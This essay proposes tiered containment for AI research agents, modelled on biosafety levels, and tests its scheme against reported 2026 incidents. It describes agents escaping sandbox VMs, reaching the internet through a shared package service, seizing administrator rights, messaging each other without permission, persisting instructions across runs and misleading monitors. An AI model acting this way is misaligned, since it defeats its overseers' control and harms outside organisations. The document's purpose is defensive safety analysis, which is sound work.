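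OpenAI's investigation supports part of this view. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI found that training then reinforced this behavior. It also believes agents began contacting one another without permission because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks. Stronger sandboxes would have limited the damage but would not have removed either tendency.

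Better training can't yet replace containment, however. An expert interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said even the leading companies cannot guarantee a model will behave as intended in every situation. Low failure rates also add up over many attempts. In one set of tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that Claude Opus 4.7 read. They succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. Anthropic concludes that safeguards in the model "can't stand alone".

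One of the original reasons for containment was to gain time. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) warned that the first AI system with human-level general ability might be unsafe, at least until researchers had studied and tested it, and proposed ways to build sandboxes for that work. The time is useful only if a developer spends it finding and correcting dangerous tendencies. A tier system could require this by basing any move to lighter containment on what the developer has learned about the model's behavior.

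### How far an agent resembles a pathogen

Research agents resemble pathogens in several ways that favor tiered containment. Both can be fairly safe in one procedure and dangerous in another, and both can harm outsiders who never agreed to the work. Staff also have to choose precautions before they fully understand what they are handling.

In 2023, stepanlos suggested that the AI counterpart of a microbe's infectiousness might be how easily and quickly a model can copy itself. Researchers have also proposed levels for things other than organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a plan for "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would put tighter controls on biological datasets that are easier to misuse with AI.

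In *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, Manheim (2024) argues that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities, but grants that the comparison can be useful to people who understand its limits. A pathogen attacks bodies, while an AI system can do harm through computers, infrastructure, and political and economic systems. More tiers would not capture that variety, so reviewers need a list of the systems that each agent can reach.

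Manheim also notes that laboratory workers accept safety rules partly to protect themselves. An engineer isn't physically harmed when their agent breaks into another company, so the tiers need stronger enforcement. stepanlos likewise suggests that AI rules may need to be legally binding. Another of Manheim's contrasts, that AI had no official body to receive incident reports, has weakened since 2024 because California now has one.

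A virus escapes a laboratory through a fault or when a person carries it out. The pipes at Pirbright may have leaked for years before foot-and-mouth virus reached a farm, but an agent searching for a way out could test many weak points in a day. Agents therefore need stricter tiers, with barriers that have withstood deliberate attacks.

Biologists have some experience with deliberate threats. GovAI says that biosecurity measures, such as tracking materials and restricting which staff can handle them, mainly guard against diversion or deliberate release. An agent that looks for ways out of its sandbox resembles an untrustworthy employee as well as a hazardous sample, so developers should limit its credentials as carefully as they build the sandbox.

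Unlike pathogens, which adapt through mutation and natural selection, OpenAI's agents left one another written instructions that carried over between runs. Training also rewarded some of their probing. Extra containment tiers would not stop either process, so developers need to wipe shared storage between runs and check what their training rewards. They also have to keep malicious instructions from spreading through permitted channels, a danger Green compares to a computer worm.

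Unlike a microbe in a laboratory, a research agent may work on its own containment, for example by writing network rules or maintaining the cluster it runs on. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors. A higher tier offers little protection if the agent can change what that tier requires. Duties should therefore be separated. Agents may propose changes to a barrier, but a person or an independently controlled system must approve them, and no agent should be able to alter the barrier around itself.

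Other differences make agents easier to manage than pathogens.

A developer can save an agent and its environment, then replay the same moment under different conditions, as Anthropic did after its Mythos 5 incident. Biologists can grow more of a virus, but they can't replay an accident from partway through. Good results from replays could justify a lighter tier for some projects. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so 1,000 runs of one model on one task provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would.

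OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model behind most of the attack, which prevented anyone from simply restarting it. No similar step can recall a virus that is already spreading between people. Reliable automatic shutdown could justify lighter containment tiers where staff would notice harm quickly and could undo it. It would not justify them for an agent that could publish secrets or delete the only copy of something, because stopping the agent would not reverse the damage.

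Staff can inspect an AI agent by reading its written reasoning and searching the records of its actions, while a microbiologist has to infer what a microbe is doing from tests. But in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that they can't contain what they can't see. Being able to inspect agents justifies better monitoring in every tier, but it is a poor reason to weaken the barriers in any tier, because an agent's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it misled one of Anthropic's in a test on the Mythos 5 incident.

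## A worked example: three research projects assigned to tiers

The following four-tier scheme is an illustration, not the policy of any company or government. It borrows heavily from the rules OpenAI and Anthropic wrote after the breaches of 2026. As with biosafety levels, each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | A sandbox with egress only to an approved list of destinations |
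| 2 | A virtual machine; no credentials that outlast the run; full logs, stored outside the virtual machine |
| 3 | No internet access, either directly or through shared services; two independent network barriers; a check of both before each run; staff able to halt the run at any time |
| 4 | Separate hardware; approval from outside the company |

Reviewers compare the project with each row of a second table, which covers the five factors. They then assign the whole project to the highest tier that any factor requires.

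| Factor | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can't reliably exploit known software flaws | Can exploit known flaws | Can find unknown flaws | Has already defeated a barrier where it will run |
| Autonomy | A person checks the work every hour | Works unattended | – | – |
| Access | Its own files and public data | Can read internal data | Can change systems that others use, or set off physical actions | Could cause severe harm that nobody could reverse |
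| Task | Has a permitted solution | May have no permitted solution | Tells the agent to attack or escape from something | – |
| Missing safeguards | None | Some filters or monitors | All filters and monitors | Safety training as well |

A project's autonomy alone never places it above Tier 2, because long unattended runs are normal in research and most are harmless. If agents can read one another's output, reviewers treat them as a single agent with their combined access.

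Reviewers place an unmeasured model one column to the right of its predecessor. This rule burdens the leading companies because their strongest models can already find unknown flaws, so each successor would start in Tier 4 until testers had measured it.

### An agent that tunes a small model

Suppose a university group wants an agent to improve a small image-recognition model, using a fixed public dataset on one machine. The agent runs on a modest open model that testers found unable to exploit known flaws reliably, and it keeps its usual safeguards. A researcher checks on the agent every hour, and the task is solvable because any improvement counts. Every factor points to Tier 1. The approved list needs one entry, a software store that the agent can download from but not upload to.

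If the group leaves the agent running overnight, the added autonomy raises the project to Tier 2. If the group switches to a model that can find unknown flaws, the added capability raises the project to Tier 3, even though the task and data are the same. The agent can work entirely offline once someone has copied the software onto the machine, so Tier 3 would barely hinder it, even if that tier may seem excessive for such dull work.

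### Several hundred agents on a shared cluster

Now suppose an AI company wants 400 agents to test changes to the way it trains a mid-sized model. Each agent works unattended for up to eight hours, starts training jobs on the company's main cluster, and writes its results to a store that the other agents read. The agents run on a released model that can exploit known flaws but found no new ones in testing. Monitors are on, but the agents run without some of the filters used in the company's product.

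The project rates Tier 2 on capability, autonomy and missing safeguards. It rates only Tier 1 on task, because an agent can complete its assignment by reporting that an idea failed. It rates Tier 3 on access, because the agents can change a cluster and a store that others use. The project therefore belongs in Tier 3.

The company could try to reach Tier 2 by giving each agent a fixed share of computers that nobody else uses and a private folder for its results. A program outside the sandboxes could then collect a few numbers from each folder for staff to read. However, the agents could no longer build on one another's findings during the run, which may be the main reason for using 400 of them. If the company wants them to be able to do that, it has to accept Tier 3.

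### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results shape the next choice. Some of these are cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells.

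GPT-5 specified mixtures for plates with 384 tiny wells. Robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. After six rounds, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698. The paper reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six months, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates.

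People loaded and unloaded the materials and controlled which ones GPT-5 could use. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and staff added those they could buy. When it noted that supposedly identical samples were giving very different results, staff adjusted the stock solutions to make them easier for the robots to dispense accurately.

Before each experiment ran, a program checked its design, including the plate layout, controls and permitted volumes. OpenAI says this prevented "paper experiments", plausible written designs that robots can't perform. The program checked for feasibility, so a dangerous experiment in the correct format might have passed. A laboratory with more hazardous materials would also need to check what an experiment could produce.

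### Standards for automated laboratories

GovAI calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including stop conditions, under which an experiment should halt until someone reviews it. It expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work at the margins of the usual safety rules. It also proposes that AI companies ask for proof of good biosafety before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities.

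In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a technical standard for connecting agents to equipment. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. The standard gives every device a common driver, software that turns simple commands such as "set temperature" into instructions for that device. The driver also gives the agent a file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits "will be enforced".

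Part of that file comes from descriptions that users write in ordinary language, so a limit could be missing or wrong. A laboratory should therefore test each limit by sending a harmless command that exceeds it. The limit counts as containment only if the driver or the device refuses the command, because a limit that the agent only reads about is an instruction it could disregard.

The standard also lets an agent write a script that devices follow without the agent reasoning at each step. This makes fast or long procedures practical, but halting the agent may not halt the robots, so stop conditions need to work at the equipment.

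Agents can also misread physical problems. When protein samples foamed during trials at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to attribute the errors to a physical cause rather than software bugs. Anthropic says such limitations still require expert oversight, and it is building further safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard openly.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. For higher-risk work, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also recommends that DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. This screening can work even if every safeguard around the agent has failed, though upgraded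 screening tools detect only some of the dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten or split into fragments.

### An agent that orders biology experiments

Suppose a company wants an agent to design enzymes and order experiments from an outside cloud laboratory. The agent can choose from 60 stocked ingredients and request new DNA. All the work takes place in cell extract, and the first enzymes are well understood and harmless.

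The biosafety level depends on the materials and the procedure, and level 1 would probably be enough for these enzymes. But the agent might order materials its task doesn't require, so the laboratory should base the level on the most dangerous thing the agent could make from the materials it can obtain. Shortening the list of materials the agent can order limits the damage it could do, much as narrower credentials do on a computer.

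The five factors determine the digital tier. The agent's orders trigger physical actions, so the access factor requires Tier 3, and no other factor requires a higher tier. Tier 3 forbids internet access, so the agent can't directly contact the laboratory, which is in another city. Instead, the agent can write each design to a file in a fixed format, and a program outside the sandbox can check the ingredients and quantities before sending it. Results come back the same way. A person approves each request for new DNA, and the supplier screens it again.

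Both classifications apply in full because each covers a danger the other doesn't. An offline sandbox wouldn't contain a spill, and a level 3 laboratory's airflow wouldn't stop an agent with internet access from ordering DNA from somewhere else. Sensible stop conditions for this project would include a volume outside the permitted range, loss of contact with the monitoring system, and growth in a sample that should contain nothing alive.

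If the company later wanted the agent to work with a pathogen that spreads between people, a committee would have to set a higher biosafety level. The digital tier would also rise, to 4, because nobody could reverse an outbreak.

### OpenAI's July evaluation under the scheme

ExploitGym told agents to attack software, and OpenAI had switched off its usual filters. Either alone would have required at least Tier 3. By the time testing resumed on July 7, staff also knew that agents had taken administrator rights over the package service. That counts as defeating a barrier in the environment where the agents would run, which requires Tier 4.

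Of the requirements, the ban on internet access through shared services would have mattered most. According to OpenAI, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on July 9. When the second tried to get online, the outbound network controls blocked the connection, and it went through the package service instead. Tier 2 would therefore have failed even though it requires a virtual machine. Its rule on credentials would not have been enough either, because after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, agents found a way to post messages without one.

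A check before each run could easily have produced the wrong result. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. A tester who tried to reach an outside address directly would have been blocked, as the agent was, and might have recorded a pass. The tester would have needed to check everything the package service could reach.

Some of the trouble would probably have happened anyway. Tier 3 forbids shared services from reaching the internet but allows agents to share an offline service. OpenAI's agents could still have set up their message board and attacked the company's internal network. Separate hardware with no link to the cluster would have made that much harder. Starting in Tier 3, the scheme should also give each run its own copy of any service the run can write to.

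The ability to halt a run would not have helped on June 27, because staff chose not to use it. Stopping everything also requires an accurate list of what is running. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the internal model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

Tier 4's requirement for outside approval might have delayed the July 7 restart. A reviewer who learned that agents had taken over the package service could have asked what the rebuilt service could still reach. But the leaders handling the incident could not have told the reviewer about the message board, because they didn't know about it.

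### Anthropic's evaluations under the scheme

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would also have belonged in Tier 3 or higher, but choosing that tier would have changed little by itself, because Anthropic already meant the tests to run without internet access and believed they did. It later acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

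Here the check before each run is the requirement that would have mattered. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even trying to reach an outside address would probably have been enough. A second network barrier would have helped only if someone had set it up separately, because one mistaken set of instructions could have left both open.

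The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This separation protected Anthropic but not the victims, which were other organisations that the agents reached over the open internet.

Full logs would not have prevented the incidents either, because Anthropic had the transcripts but generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the runs had ended. No tier would have made the agents less reckless or their targets easier to reach. The scheme lets staff halt a run but doesn't require that the agent have a working way to stop, which the agent in the January incident lacked. Adding this requirement to every tier would take little effort.

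### Why these results are weak evidence for the scheme

The scheme does well on the 2026 incidents partly because its author knew about them. Tier 3's ban on indirect internet access copies a rule that OpenAI wrote after its agents used that route. In the spring, a reviewer might well have counted the package service as a safety measure, since OpenAI had installed it partly to reduce direct contact between sandboxes and the outside world.

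The same caution applies to the companies' claims about what would have worked. OpenAI is confident that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack in time, but while investigating the attack, it improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behavior involved. If the current system benefited from that work, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

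Explanations can change too, as they did in September, when Anthropic said it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. A scheme built in August and based on the July explanation might have put too much weight on how testers word their prompts.

A fairer test would give reviewers the plans for 100 past projects, written before anyone knew the results, including the few that led to breaches. The reviewers would assign tiers without knowing which projects those were. We could then count how many dangerous projects they would have caught and how many harmless ones they would have slowed down. Companies have the records to try this, though reviewers who had read the news would recognise the most famous cases.

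### What the scheme costs each project

The university group would need perhaps an hour to set up its sandbox. Even Tier 3 would take it little more than a day, mostly to copy software and test the barriers.

Containing the 400 agents would take far more work. If each agent starts three runs a day and checking a run takes five minutes, the 1,200 daily checks would take 100 hours, the full-time work of more than 12 people. Software would have to do the checking, and a team other than the one that set up the network should write it. The company would also need an offline software store, and agents would have to wait whenever they needed a package that staff had not yet added.

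Work on this scale can disrupt a whole company. For a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. The effort covered much more than containing agents, so it gives an upper limit on how much one Tier 3 project would disrupt a company. Most of that disruption would also happen only once.

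Losing live internet access may be the biggest drawback of containment for the biology project. GPT-5 worked without it for the first three rounds at Ginkgo. Results jumped in the fourth, when Smith and colleagues gave the model internet access, a computer and data analysis software. But they also gave it an important new paper and more detailed data in that round, and they had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can tell from this how much the internet contributed. A stored library of papers might preserve much of the benefit.

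Human review would slow the biology project less. Ginkgo ran 480 plates in about six months, or fewer than three a day, so one person could look over the plan for each plate. That person probably couldn't judge every mixture, since a plate held 78 different ones.

### Where careful reviewers would disagree

Reviewers of the image-recognition project might disagree about whether a very capable model needs Tier 3 for ordinary work on public data. One could argue that the agent has no reason to leave its sandbox. Another could point to the OpenAI agents that tried to get online in May because they needed a file.

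The cluster project's tier depends on what counts as changing a system that others use. If agents can only add jobs to a queue, with a fixed limit on each job, one reviewer might consider that a narrow request and choose Tier 2. Another might see the queue as the kind of shared service that an agent could take over. The reviewers could settle part of this disagreement by first having a skilled tester, or another agent under supervision, attack the queue.

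The biology project could reasonably go in Tier 3 or Tier 4. A reviewer who chose Tier 3 would be relying on the short list of ingredients and on the people who approve new DNA. A more cautious reviewer might expect those people to pay less attention after 200 uneventful orders, and might doubt that anyone can predict what a newly designed enzyme will do. Requiring the higher tier whenever two reviewers disagree would delay the university group by a day, but it could delay this company by weeks while it bought separate hardware and waited for outside approval.
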